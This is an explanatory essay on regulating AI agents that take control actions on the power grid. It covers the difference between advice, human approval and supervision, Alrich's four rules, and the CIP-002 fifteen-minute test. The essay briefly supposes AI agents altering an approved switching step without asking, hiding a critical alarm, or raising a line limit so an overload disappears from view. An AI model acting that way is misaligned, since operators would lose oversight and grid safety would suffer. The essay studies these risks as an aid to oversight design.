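# Whether AI agents may take control actions on the electric power grid: the regulatory compliance arguments

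## How the grid is operated and who makes its rules

The bulk electric system (BES) is North America's high-voltage transmission network and its larger generators. Certified system operators run it around the clock from control centers, under mandatory reliability standards backed by fines. Utilities already use AI to advise these operators. A newer question is whether a utility may let an AI agent, software that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal, take a control action itself. A control action changes the state of the grid, for example by opening a circuit breaker or raising a generator's output. The answer depends partly on how quickly someone or something must act, and partly on the wording of rules that mostly predate the technology.

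### Inside a control center

Electricity is hard to store cheaply in large amounts, so generators have to produce it at the moment customers use it. It also flows over every path open to it, so operators cannot direct it the way a valve directs water. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff guide from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), gives these as the two basic reasons a grid is difficult to run. When one line fails, its load shifts at once onto the others, and problems can spread faster than people can follow them.

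Grid operators follow the N-1 criterion, which means that the grid must at every moment be able to survive the sudden loss of its most important generator or line. After such a loss, operators must adjust the grid so that it could survive the next one too.

Operators monitor and control the grid through software. The main program is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects measurements such as voltages, power flows and breaker positions, and carries commands back to the equipment. A state estimator turns those measurements into a consistent estimate of conditions across the whole network, filling in values where meters have failed. Contingency analysis uses that estimate to simulate possible failures and find out which would overload equipment. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of power plants from the control center. Only SCADA and automatic generation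 control send commands to equipment, while the other two programs compute results for someone to read.

Most of an operator's decisions in a shift are routine: which generators to call on, when to switch in equipment that holds up the voltage, how much spare capacity to keep ready, and whether a line can be taken out of service for repair. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, list three things an operator can do when the grid nears or passes a limit: shift production from one plant to another, switch lines so that power takes a different route, or adjust customers' demand. Adjusting demand includes load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to keep the rest supplied. They write that switching is neglected because the usual tools don't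 work out which rearrangement would help.

A major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms, and the problems behind them have different deadlines, so the operator has to decide what to deal with first while still working out what has happened. Some of the most important tasks are so rare that, as Cassiadoro and colleagues note, an operator may go a whole career without performing them but must still be able to.

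Three kinds of organization share this work. A transmission operator is responsible for the transmission lines in its area, and a balancing authority keeps supply and demand equal within its boundary. A reliability coordinator monitors a wide region and has the authority to give the other two orders. FERC counted about 174 transmission operators, 101 balancing authorities and 16 reliability coordinators. Operators spend much of their day on the phone with other control rooms.

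### From milliseconds to half an hour

Much of the grid's control happens without an operator. When lightning or a tree causes a short circuit, a protective relay detects the abnormal current and trips a circuit breaker, typically within a tenth of a second. Engineers measure these times in cycles of the alternating current. At 60 cycles a second, a tenth of a second is six cycles.

The loss of a large power plant sets off a slower sequence. Demand exceeds supply, so generators across the interconnected grid begin to slow down, which lowers the frequency below its normal 60 cycles a second. The momentum of the spinning machines briefly resists the change. Then governors, devices that monitor each turbine's speed, feed in more steam or water before any operator can react. Over the next seconds and minutes, automatic generation control sends selected plants new instructions to bring the frequency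 back to normal. If the frequency falls very low in the meantime, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers.

Human operators act on a scale of minutes, and how long they have depends on the limit involved. The most critical limits are interconnection reliability operating limits, whose violation could lead to instability or to outages that cascade from one area to the next. NERC's standard *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) forbids a transmission operator to stay outside such a limit for longer than Tv, a time specific to that limit. The definition, reproduced in PS-Wiki's *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*, caps every Tv at thirty minutes, so a given limit may allow less than the thirty minutes often stated in summaries of the rules. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe these limits as calling for immediate action, and give five minutes as the response time for a severe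 frequency deviation.

The same standard requires each transmission operator to ensure that present conditions are assessed at least every thirty minutes, and to start a corrective plan when an assessment shows that the grid has exceeded a limit. An AI agent would mostly take on decisions like these, which a person now has minutes to weigh. Software that needs several seconds to reason through a problem would be too slow to do a relay's job.

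### Who writes the rules

For four decades the industry's operating rules were voluntary. On August 14, 2003, overheated power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and switched off. The alarm system in the control room had failed, and operators spent about an hour and a half trying to understand the problem while more lines overloaded. The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded in 2005 with section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which made reliability standards mandatory.

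The law gives an unusual role to a nonprofit, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which both writes the standards and enforces them. FERC, the government regulator, can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it cannot write one itself. Six regional entities do most of the day-to-day enforcement under NERC's supervision. In Canada, the authority to adopt the standards lies mainly with the provinces.

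Section 215 does not cover local distribution lines, which are generally below 100 kilovolts and carry power to homes and most businesses. State utility commissions regulate those lines and retail service, according to FERC's page on grid reliability. NERC does register several hundred distribution companies for certain duties, and TOP-001-6 requires them to follow a transmission operator's instructions unless doing so would be physically impossible, unsafe or unlawful. Still, an AI agent that only rerouted power among neighborhood lines would mostly fall under state regulation.

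Anyone directly and materially affected by grid reliability may propose a new standard by submitting a written request. If there is enough agreement that the standard is needed, NERC's standards committee appoints a drafting team, mostly volunteers from the industry. NERC posts the draft for at least 45 days of public comment. To pass the ballot that follows, at least 75 percent of the people and organizations that joined the pool for that ballot must vote, and two-thirds of the weighted vote must be in favor. The weighting keeps any one of ten groups, including transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies, from dominating the vote. Drafts often go through several rounds.

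After the ballot, NERC's board adopts or rejects the text but can't amend it. The agenda in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) includes this step for two revised security standards, one on monitoring internal networks and one on physical protection. Finally, the standard goes to FERC, which considers whether it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest." FERC also checks whether the standard clearly states who must comply and provides an objective way to measure compliance, and a standard for AI agents would have to do both.

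According to FERC, this whole process can take as little as four months but usually takes a year or more. The standards for data centers are an example of an urgent case. On July 16, 2026, FERC told NERC to file standards for large computing loads by the end of the year (POWER Magazine, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The drafts had passed their final ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). That was about four months after FERC's order, but NERC had already set up a task force on the problem in August 2024.

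NERC is also changing how it develops standards. Mitchell (2026), in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, reports that the board accepted recommendations in February 2026, including simpler balloting and faster routes for urgent projects. NERC took comments on the necessary rule changes in May and June. A standard on AI agents might therefore follow a slightly different process from the one described here.

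Each company or organization on NERC's register, called a responsible entity in the standards, must comply with the standards in force that apply to its functions. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the Department of Energy in April 2024, put the number of registered entities at over 1,800. The regional entities check compliance through scheduled audits, spot checks and investigations, and companies also report their own violations. Auditors work from evidence, such as the dated logs, voice recordings or electronic messages that a transmission operator can produce to show that it acted to keep its area reliable.

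Base penalties run from $1,000 to about $1.3 million a day, although regulators can close minor cases without a penalty if the company fixes the problem. After a 2008 blackout in Florida, the utility Florida Power & Light settled for $25 million. A registered company may hand a task to a contractor, but it is still responsible if the contractor does the job badly.

Two groups of standards matter for AI, the operating standards and the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The operating standards set how closely supply must match demand, how quickly operators must correct a violated limit, and what training operators need. The CIP standards mostly cover the computers, though one of them, CIP-014, covers physical attacks on substations. They require a company to identify the systems whose loss or misuse would harm the grid, sort them into high, medium and low impact, control physical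 and electronic access to them, and prepare for attacks. A command to open a breaker can meet the operating standards and still violate the CIP standards if it came from someone who had no permission to log on. The CIP standards change with technology. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* describes FERC's approval of 11 updated CIP standards that make room for virtualization, which means running several simulated computers on one physical machine.

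### What an AI agent is

The industry uses the word AI for very different things. NERC's 2024 comments list possible uses ranging from predicting demand to controlling voltage and frequency. The list deserves modest weight because NERC called its view preliminary and disclosed in a footnote that it drew in part on AI-generated material.

A forecasting model uses data such as the weather and past consumption to predict tomorrow's demand, and whoever reads the forecast decides what to do. Fixed control logic, such as a relay's, acts by itself, but only in the way an engineer has set it to. Anyone with the settings can work out beforehand what the relay should do at a given current.

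An AI agent also acts, and it works out how as it goes. It is usually a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, connected to software tools. Given a goal, the agent picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next step, until it judges the goal met or gives up. Suppose a utility asked one to relieve an overloaded line. It might read the flows from SCADA, draw up a switching plan, drop it because a simulation shows low voltage somewhere else, try another and send the commands to the breakers. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, and on another day the agent might choose a different one. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, since real emergencies seldom match the prepared plan, but it also worries critics.

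### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026, Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* described a discussion among a few well-known people in grid security about "how – not whether" the CIP standards could be expanded to allow AI on the systems they cover. Tom Alrich, the consultant on the CIP standards who wrote the article, had observed the discussion but named none of the participants, so readers have only his account of what they proposed. He objected strongly, arguing that nobody can fully audit or reliably correct a large language model, so the access rules should never treat an AI agent like a vetted employee. He saw no CIP problem with AI that only advises because, he said, it has no effect on the grid within fifteen minutes. The dispute raises the questions of where advice ends and control begins, whether the fifteen-minute test really leaves advisory AI outside the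 standards, whether the rules treat an agent that logs on to a protected system as a person or as software, and whether a certified person must operate the grid, given how much of it already runs automatically. It also raises the questions of how much testing and auditing would be enough, whether having a person approve each action would make the arrangement safer or only slower, and what an attacker could do with an agent that holds the controls.

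## The difference between advising an operator and controlling the grid

Alrich objects to AI that controls the grid but not to AI that advises, so the boundary between the two matters, and the word "control" marks it poorly. A white paper that NERC published in November 2024 sorts AI in grid operations into three modes: active control, co-pilot and decision-making support. The names of the last two suggest that a person still makes the decision. But active control includes both systems that wait for a person's final approval and systems that don't. Two utilities could both truthfully report AI in active control even if one requires an operator's approval before the system acts and the other informs the operator only afterwards.

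### Four arrangements

It is more useful to ask who or what sends the command to the equipment, and what happens if the operator does nothing.

An advisory AI gives the operator information or a proposal. The operator decides what to do and does it through the ordinary controls. The AI cannot send commands to the equipment, so a proposal has no effect on the grid if the operator ignores it.

Under human approval, the AI prepares a specific control action, and software carries it out once a person accepts it. As with advice, nothing happens if the operator does nothing. The difference is that software now connects the AI's output to the equipment, with a person's approval required in between.

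Under human supervision, the AI acts by itself while an operator watches and can interrupt or override it. If the operator does nothing, the action goes ahead. This counts as supervision only if the operator is actually watching and can step in while it still matters. Otherwise the action is unsupervised, and people learn what the AI did from a log or from the effects. Engineers can still restrict in advance what an unsupervised AI may do.

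Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, make the same distinction and call it crucial. Their table of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure separates "human-in-the-loop" systems, which need a person's approval, from "human-on-the-loop" systems, which a person supervises and can override. They would require approval for restoring service and reconfiguring a network, use supervision for steady operation, and reserve a third mode, full automation, for work too fast for people. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems but doesn't prohibit fully automated operation.

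Their fourth mode, "human-in-command", differs in kind from the others. People set the goals, the safety limits and the point at which a problem must go to a person, and the AI works inside those limits. This doesn't determine who approves each action, so an AI could be under human command in this sense and still open a breaker with nobody watching. Sharma and Pursiainen allow for this, since they expect real systems to run several modes at once.

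Their table has no row for plain advice, but the scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does. An agent at level A1 may analyze and recommend but cannot itself cause a consequential effect. An A2 agent needs approval for each consequential action, an A3 agent acts alone within set bounds, and an A4 agent may also delegate some of its authority to other agents. This scale also has a gap, because A3 covers an agent acting alone whether or not anyone is watching.

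*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses "approval" more loosely. It calls the user an "approver" if the agent asks for help when it fails, reaches a high-risk state, or meets a condition the user has set. The agent otherwise acts alone. Suppose a utility ran such an agent, and it asked before shedding load but adjusted generators without asking. The utility would have human approval for load shedding but, at most, human supervision for the generators. Each action has to be classified separately because one product can fall into several classes.

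AI already advises operators in the control room. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa et al., 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that recommends ways to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. It offers several plans and lists the advantages and drawbacks of each, because an operator given a single recommendation can only accept or reject it. The operators decide what to do and carry it out themselves. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would consider more advanced arrangements only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable enough.

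### Alrich's four rules

A year before the dispute of 2026, Alrich proposed a test of whether advice is only advice. Writing in February 2025 in Energy Central's *AI and Critical Infrastructure*, he predicted overwhelming pressure on infrastructure companies to let AI make operational decisions. He had once thought that regulators would need detailed restrictions, for example on how developers train the models. He now thought four rules would be enough:

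1. The AI model never makes an operational decision on its own.
2. No time limit applies after which the model decides in the person's place.
3. If the person makes no decision, the model raises no objection.
4. No policy obliges the person to accept the model's recommendation.

Any definition of advice needs the first rule, which excludes both supervised and unsupervised action. Its weak point is the word "decision", because a model that examines fifty possible remedies and displays two has already made an important choice, even though a person makes the final one.

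Rule two already follows from rule one, because a model that acts when the operator's time to respond runs out has decided by itself. Stating it separately keeps a designer from describing the operator's silence as consent. The rule bars the AI from acting by default when the operator doesn't answer, but it doesn't give operators unlimited time, since an overheating line sags at the same rate whatever the software does.

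The third rule is the hardest to defend as written. Alrich worries that people will give in to something like peer pressure from a language model, and a program that argues with a tired operator could well have that effect. But the operator still makes the decision after the program objects. A strict reading would also block useful warnings. The operators in Ohio in 2003 had too little warning, and a program that detected that a line was still overloaded should report it again. A narrower rule would let the software repeat facts, such as the loading and the minutes remaining, but forbid it to keep arguing for its own recommendation. That would be a rule about good advice, though, and an arrangement could break it and still be advisory.

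Rule four is necessary because a company could order its operators to enter whatever the AI recommends. The AI would then be making the decisions, even though the operators enter the commands. Milder policies are harder to classify as advice or control. For example, a company might let operators refuse any recommendation but require a written explanation only when they refuse, which makes accepting easier than refusing.

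Alrich would also protect the operator's freedom to do nothing for now, which conflicts with a transmission operator's duty to correct an exceeded limit. The rule still works if it means that the operator can always reject the AI's proposal, even when some action is required. It also needs careful reading when a reliability coordinator accepts an AI's advice and orders a transmission operator to carry it out. A person has still made the decision, but in the coordinator's control room.

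All four rules concern who decides rather than what sends the command, so a design in which software acts on an operator's click can satisfy all of them. The rules also don't stop an operator from accepting every proposal out of habit, a danger that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls "meaningless approvals". Alrich recognized this danger in Energy Central a year later, when he made an exception for people who would blindly do whatever an AI told them.

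He also left the fastest decisions, those that substations need within milliseconds, to relays and programmable controllers that respond predictably. Sharma and Pursiainen, however, give millisecond-level load balancing as a use for fully automated AI, provided that the surrounding design keeps it safe. This disagreement hardly affects AI agents, which are too slow for that work.

### One overload, five designs

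A transmission line's normal rating is the loading it can carry continuously, or at least for a long period. Its emergency ratings are higher but apply only for a set time, typically from 15 minutes to four hours according to NERC's *Project 2014-03 SOL Exceedance White Paper* (2015). They assume some acceptable loss of equipment life, according to OpenEI's *Emergency Rating*. PJM runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, and its *Manual 03* (2026) gives dispatchers between 5 and 30 minutes to correct an actual overload, depending on the loading and the line.

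In this invented example, a line with a normal rating of 1,000 megawatts is carrying 1,120, or 112 percent, and its owner allows 20 minutes at that loading. An AI immediately finds that lowering plant A's output and raising plant B's by the same amount would remove the overload. Each megawatt shifted takes 0.6 megawatts off the line, so removing 120 megawatts requires a shift of 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 megawatts. Both plants can change their output by 25 megawatts a minute, so the shift takes eight minutes and the command has to go out by minute 12.

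| Design | Who or what sends the command | If the operator does nothing | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI shows the change on a screen | The operator, through the usual controls | The overload continues | Advice |
| Software makes the change on one click | Software, after the click | The overload continues | Human approval |
| Software makes the change after 10 minutes unless the operator refuses | Software, at minute 10 | The overload ends at minute 18 | Human supervision |
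| Software makes the change at once, and the operator may reverse it | Software, at minute 0 | The overload ends at minute 8 | Human supervision |
| Software makes the change at once and only logs it | Software, at minute 0 | The overload ends at minute 8 | Unsupervised action |

Descriptions of AI assistants often leave unclear whether the operator carries out the AI's recommendation or only approves it. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) sets out a procedure for overloaded lines in which the dispatcher gets a recommendation with its predicted effect and the AI's confidence, then accepts it, asks for more information or looks for another remedy. The recommendation is advice if the dispatcher still has to enter the new plant outputs after accepting it, but if accepting sends those outputs to the plants, the dispatcher is approving a control action.

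Dispatchers already work with something close to the one-click design, without an AI agent. Every five minutes, PJM runs a program that calculates how much each plant should produce, shifting production between plants when necessary to keep lines within their limits. The program takes about a minute and a half to solve each case, and dispatchers have about two minutes to review the results, according to PJM training slides (2024). An earlier PJM presentation (2018) describes the review as a check for reasonableness, in which the dispatcher picks the solution that best fits the expected demand. Once the dispatcher approves the new signals, generators must follow them under a rule quoted in *Desired Dispatch Operations* (Baizman, 2023). An operator in the invented case who took the same two minutes to review would have ten minutes left.

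An operator who doesn't respond during the ten-minute delay hasn't approved the action. They may have spent those ten minutes on the phone about a worse problem, and the 200 megawatts would move anyway. Unlike immediate action, the delay lets the operator refuse before any plant has moved. But it also uses up half of the 20 minutes allowed. The shift finishes at minute 18, so a plant that responded a little slowly could leave the line overloaded past the time limit.

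When the software acts at once, the operator's right to reverse an action is useful only to the extent that the action can be undone. If the operator objects at minute 4, 100 megawatts have already moved, and moving them back takes another four minutes. At minute 8 the line is carrying 1,120 megawatts again, with 12 minutes left for a different remedy, which is awkward but workable. Had the AI shed load instead, the operator could reconnect the customers but could not undo their outage. The operator would have real control over an action like that only with a chance to refuse it beforehand.

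The last design is unsupervised even if an engineer reads a perfect log the next morning. An emergency off switch wouldn't change that unless someone was watching closely enough to use it in time.

Under Alrich's rules, the screen and click designs pass and the other three fail. His 2026 position may be stricter about the click design, because he opposes giving an AI agent electronic access to the protected systems. He would presumably object if the agent logged on to send the approved command, but he might not object if a separate program sent only what the operator had accepted.

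### Where the boundary is harder to find

A switching order is a list of steps for opening and closing devices in a safe sequence. Utilities already have software that writes these lists for local distribution lines after a fault. Oracle's *Generating a Switch Plan with FLISR in Manual Mode* describes a mode in which the operator inspects the software's solutions, adjusts them if necessary, has it generate a plan and reviews the result. The operator can then work through each step or let the software execute all of them. Oracle's *Setting the System FLISR Mode* describes an automatic mode in which the software writes the plan and executes it. The same list of steps can therefore be advice, a proposal for approval or a record of what the software is doing on its own.

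An AI agent that writes switching orders complicates human approval because it may revise its plan as it goes. Suppose an operator approves a twelve-step plan and the agent changes step nine after seeing an unexpected voltage. The operator never approved the new step. To preserve human approval, the agent would have to stop and ask again unless the operator had approved that alternative in advance.

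An AI that suppresses alarms takes no control action, because it sends no command to any equipment, but it may still determine what the operator does. Operators do need help with the flood of alarms in a major disturbance, and Sharma and Pursiainen recommend systems that show people only the most relevant information. Leyli-abadi and colleagues likewise count an AI that gathers and combines information as compatible with full human control. That seems right if the AI only ranks the alarms and keeps them all accessible. But all four of Alrich's rules could hold even if the AI hid the one alarm that reports the overloaded line, because the rules protect the operator's freedom to choose and assume that the operator knows there is a choice to make. Suppression is better treated as an unsupervised decision about information, with its own limits on what the AI may hide.

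An AI can control the grid without issuing a command, most clearly by changing the limits another program enforces. Line ratings can vary with conditions, because wind and cold air let a line carry more. At PJM, transmission owners may send in ratings that their monitoring systems update continuously. PJM's software checks each new set and uses it if it passes. Suppose an AI calculated those ratings and cut the limit on the invented line from 1,120 megawatts to 1,000 while the line was carrying 1,120. The dispatch program would then look for a way to take 120 megawatts off the line, although the AI had sent nothing to any power plant. If the AI instead wrongly raised the limit from 1,000 to 1,150, the screen would no longer show the overload, and nobody would act while the line heated up.

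In the first of these cases, a dispatcher may still approve the resulting shift between plants, but that approval does not cover the limit that made the shift necessary. PJM's operators can step in earlier by switching to a manual mode, in which they must review and approve each new set of ratings before it takes effect. If an AI set the ratings, operators in this mode would approve each set instead of only supervising the AI, but they would have another stream of decisions to make.

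## The fifteen-minute test and AI that only advises

The CIP standards classify computer systems by how soon their failure or misuse would harm the grid, not by whether they advise or control. Alrich's defense of advisory AI therefore depends on how one definition applies to software that only gives advice.

### How CIP-002 picks out the systems to protect

CIP-002 determines which computer systems the other CIP cybersecurity standards protect. Each responsible entity must go through its control centers, substations, power plants and a few other kinds of facility and identify the BES Cyber Systems there. Three definitions in NERC's glossary build on one another. NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) prints them beside their revised forms, and the current versions amount to this:

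- A Cyber Asset is a programmable electronic device, including its hardware, software and data.
- A BES Cyber Asset is a Cyber Asset that, "if rendered unavailable, degraded, or misused ..." of going wrong or failing to work when needed, harm equipment whose own loss would affect the reliable operation of the grid.
- A BES Cyber System is one or more BES Cyber Assets that the responsible entity groups together to perform one or more reliability tasks.

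The fifteen-minute limit applies to the harm to equipment, such as an overload on a line. Wider effects on the grid may come later. According to the background notes to the current standard, which NERC's *CIP-002-8* (2024) reproduces in a marked-up draft, the count starts when someone activates or exploits the compromise. The test could therefore still cover a system even if an attacker's code sat unused in it for a year. A company also cannot exclude a system on the grounds that a backup would take over.

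In March 2026, in its order on virtualization, FERC approved revised definitions under which a BES Cyber Asset can also be a Virtual Cyber Asset. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2024) describes a Virtual Cyber Asset as a virtual machine without the underlying hardware. An AI tool running in its own virtual machine on a utility's server could therefore itself be a BES Cyber Asset. The revisions keep the fifteen-minute test, and the only change to "BES Cyber System" is an official abbreviation, BCS.

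The revised definitions become mandatory on the first day of the first calendar quarter starting at least 24 months after the order took effect on May 26, 2026. That works out to July 1, 2028, although Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives April 1. Companies may adopt the definitions sooner if they notify their regional entity.

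Each BES Cyber System also gets an impact rating, which depends mostly on the facility it serves. Systems at the most important control centers, including those of reliability coordinators, are rated high. The medium rating covers, for example, systems at substations that operate at 500 kilovolts or more, and everything else is low. A company must list its high and medium systems individually, but for low-impact systems it only has to identify the facilities that contain them, and the required protections are much lighter. The company must review the results at least every 15 calendar months and have a senior manager or delegate approve them. Failing to identify or correctly rate a system can itself violate CIP-002.

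### Alrich's argument

The argument in Energy Central takes only a few sentences. Laid out in full, it has three premises:

1. A language model that only gives advice has no effect on the bulk electric system within fifteen minutes.
2. The CIP requirements apply only to systems that have such an effect.
3. The person who receives the advice already has permission to use the BES Cyber System.

The first two premises imply that no CIP requirement applies to the model. All three together imply that the person may act on the model's advice without a compliance problem, just as they might act on a colleague's suggestion.

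The standards cover an agent that can operate a breaker for the same reason. If it opened the wrong breaker, it would disconnect a line almost at once. The definition concerns what would happen if the agent failed or someone misused it, so it doesn't matter how rarely the agent acts or how well it has performed. The standards would still cover the agent if an operator could close the breaker again, since the line would already be out of service. The agent would fall outside the standards only if the equipment it controlled didn't matter to the bulk electric system, as with most neighborhood distribution lines.

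### Whether advice can take effect in fifteen minutes

The first premise is doubtful. Before FERC approved the fifteen-minute test in 2013, it asked what the time limit was for. NERC answered that it was a measurable substitute for "real-time operations", and that the test would generally include systems "that provide input to an operator for real-time operations", along with those that trigger automatic operations. It would typically exclude systems that collect data for engineering analysis or maintenance decisions, such as when to service a transformer. FERC approved the definition on that understanding. An advisory AI gives input to an operator, so the test would probably include it if the advice is for real-time operations.

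This doesn't settle every case, because NERC also told FERC that the answer depends on how a company uses a particular system. The utility NIPSCO complained that it wasn't clear how to carry out the test, and another commenter called the fifteen-minute limit arbitrary. FERC was unsure enough to order a survey of which systems companies were including and leaving out, and it reserved the right to reconsider the limit.

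Alrich reads the test more narrowly in *Back to the "Definitions Wars"*. He writes that a cloud service, which runs on a supplier's computers, meets the definition only if it has a real-time impact, and he takes that to imply "a direct connection to a sensor or actuator". An AI that only advises has no direct connection to an actuator, because a person stands between them. But no such connection appears in the definition. And if a connection to a sensor is enough, an AI that reads live measurements through SCADA might qualify even on Alrich's reading.

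The best support for Alrich is the word "would" in the test. Bad advice harms equipment only if an operator follows it, and a good operator will often notice that something is wrong. An agent that operates breakers has no such check. The rule against counting backups doesn't clearly defeat this argument, because it is about duplicate equipment and computer systems, and an operator's judgment is neither.

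Still, operators do follow advice, and a mistaken recommendation can worsen an overload within fifteen minutes even though the AI sends no command. The invented line from the previous section is carrying 1,120 megawatts against a normal rating of 1,000. Suppose the AI confuses the two plants and recommends raising plant A and lowering plant B. The operator accepts the advice at minute 5 and enters the new outputs through the usual controls. The plants shift 25 megawatts a minute, which adds 25 × 0.6 = 15 megawatts a minute to the line. After eight minutes, at minute 13, the line is carrying 1,120 + (8 × 15) = 1,240 megawatts, or 124 percent of its normal rating.

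State estimation and contingency analysis also send no commands. Control centers normally run them as part of an energy management system, the larger software package that includes SCADA, and FERC's 2013 order lists these systems among those the test will typically capture. If an attacker altered the state estimate so that an overloaded line looked normal, the operator might do nothing while the line heated up. An AI that did the same job during live operations would be hard to treat differently. A copy that planners use to study next month's repairs could fall outside the test.

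The comparison has a weakness, because NERC lets companies decide how broadly to draw a BES Cyber System, and a company may treat its whole energy management system as one. State estimation might then come under the standards because it belongs to the same system as SCADA, without anyone deciding whether its results alone could cause harm within fifteen minutes.

The guidance to CIP-002 gives some further support for including advisory tools, because it lists situational awareness, roughly the operator's knowledge of what is happening on the grid, among the services that covered systems support. Some auditors started from that list when deciding what to cover. Alrich (2013), in *CIP-002-5 Wars of Religion Part I*, objected that the requirements never mention those services and that companies should start from the definition of a BES Cyber Asset. He seems right about where to start. A tool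 that helps operators understand the grid is a candidate for coverage, but it still has to meet the fifteen-minute test.

So the first premise is true of advice about tomorrow and probably false of advice that operators use for decisions in the next few minutes. Alrich's conclusion is too broad, though this doesn't mean that the CIP standards forbid real-time advice. If a tool is part of a high- or medium-impact BES Cyber System, the company has to protect it against malicious code, control who can use it, plan for its recovery and track changes to it. The company would struggle to track changes to a language model that its supplier updates without notice.

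Running such a tool in the cloud would be even harder. Alrich explains that the current definitions start from individual devices, and that cloud customers can't keep track of the devices their software runs on. A utility that wanted real-time advice from a large commercial model might therefore be unable to show compliance, even if nothing carried out the advice automatically.

### Five tools

The likely results for five kinds of tool are below, assuming that each one serves a control center on the bulk electric system.

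| Tool | What could go wrong within fifteen minutes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster of tomorrow's demand | Very little, since operators have hours to correct the plan | Outside the test |
| Live alarm summarizer | The summary omits an overloaded line, and nobody acts | Covered |
| Chatbot for operating procedures | An operator follows a wrong step during an emergency | Depends on its use |
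| One-click redispatch tool | Software sends the wrong outputs to power plants after a click | Covered |
| Acting agent | The agent opens the wrong breaker | Covered |

A demand forecaster that otherwise wouldn't meet the fifteen-minute test could meet it if it predicted demand for the next ten minutes and fed a dispatch program like PJM's. An alarm summarizer could stop meeting the test if engineers used it only to review a disturbance the next morning.

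The chatbot is the hardest of the five to classify. Operators could keep the same procedures in a paper binder, which the CIP standards wouldn't treat as a BES Cyber Asset because paper isn't programmable. A chatbot that finds an approved page and displays it unchanged is close to the binder. One that summarizes the switching steps can omit a step, and an operator restoring a line may not have time to check. A company could reasonably treat the chatbot as outside the test if its staff used it only for training and planning, but it would need a better argument if they also used it in emergencies.

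With one-click redispatch, a company might separate the language model from the program that sends the commands and declare only the program a BES Cyber System. This is better engineering than giving the model direct access to the controls. But the model would still be giving input to an operator for a real-time decision, so under NERC's 2013 explanation the test would still apply to it.

GridMind, a research tool from Argonne National Laboratory, can fall on either side of the fifteen-minute test, depending on what it is asked. It uses language models to coordinate several AI agents, including one that schedules power production and one that simulates hurricane damage, and operators can question it in ordinary language. An operator who asked about a storm expected in two days would have plenty of time to find a mistake in the answer. If a dispatcher asked it how to relieve a line that was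 overloaded now, the answer could affect the grid within minutes.

The test's result depends on how staff use the tool, so it can change even if the software doesn't. Suppose a utility buys an assistant for next-day planning and classifies it as outside the test, and then a dispatcher starts consulting it during emergencies. The utility might not notice until its next review, which could be more than a year away. A written limit on when staff may use the tool would help if the utility also checked that they followed it. *Standard Application Guide CIP-002-5.1* (Bender, Child and colleagues, 2015), which NERC and the regional entities endorsed, recommends having at least one record besides the written process to show that a company complied. For an AI assistant, that record could be its log of what staff asked and when.

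### What applies to a tool outside the test

The second premise also needs correcting, because the CIP standards restrict some information and some connected equipment even when neither could harm the grid within fifteen minutes.

BES Cyber System Information is information about a BES Cyber System that someone could use to gain unauthorized access to it or otherwise threaten its security. NERC's examples include unpublished security procedures, collections of network addresses and the layout of the system's network. A single device name or an address without context doesn't count if it poses no threat by itself. CIP-004 requires companies to control who has access to this information, and CIP-011 requires them to protect it and to prevent leaks when they reuse or dispose of equipment. Alrich accepts that these rules may apply to cloud software that handles such information, and notes that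 a NERC team has already spent two or three years adapting the rules to cloud storage.

Much grid data falls outside the definition. An operator who tells a chatbot that a line is carrying 1,120 megawatts reveals nothing about how to break into the computers that run the grid, though other confidentiality rules may still restrict the message. But if an engineer pastes in a control center's firewall settings and asks for an explanation, the company has probably sent BES Cyber System Information to the chatbot's supplier. Details that are harmless on their own can also add up. If an employee mentions network addresses in separate conversations and these are kept, the supplier may end up with the kind of collection that the definition covers. The procedures chatbot could thus pass the fifteen-minute test easily and still need strict controls, because some of the procedures it stores may be about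 security.

Slides by NREL, a US national laboratory for energy research, advise utilities to develop their own AI models to avoid concerns about the CIP standards. Running a model on the utility's own computers keeps information away from an outside supplier, but it doesn't change the result of the fifteen-minute test, which depends on what the model could do to the grid. The model may also fall under the standards for another reason, depending on where the utility installs it.

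High- and medium-impact systems on ordinary computer networks sit inside an electronic security perimeter, a boundary that controls what can communicate with them. Any other device on the network inside that boundary is a Protected Cyber Asset and takes the impact rating of the highest-impact system there. NERC's examples include file servers and networked printers, which need not affect the grid themselves. An attacker who took over such a device could use it to reach the systems around it. An AI server on the same network would also be a Protected Cyber Asset, even if it only answered questions unrelated to the grid. Under the revised definition, an AI tool can also become a Protected Cyber Asset by sharing a processor or memory with a BES Cyber System.

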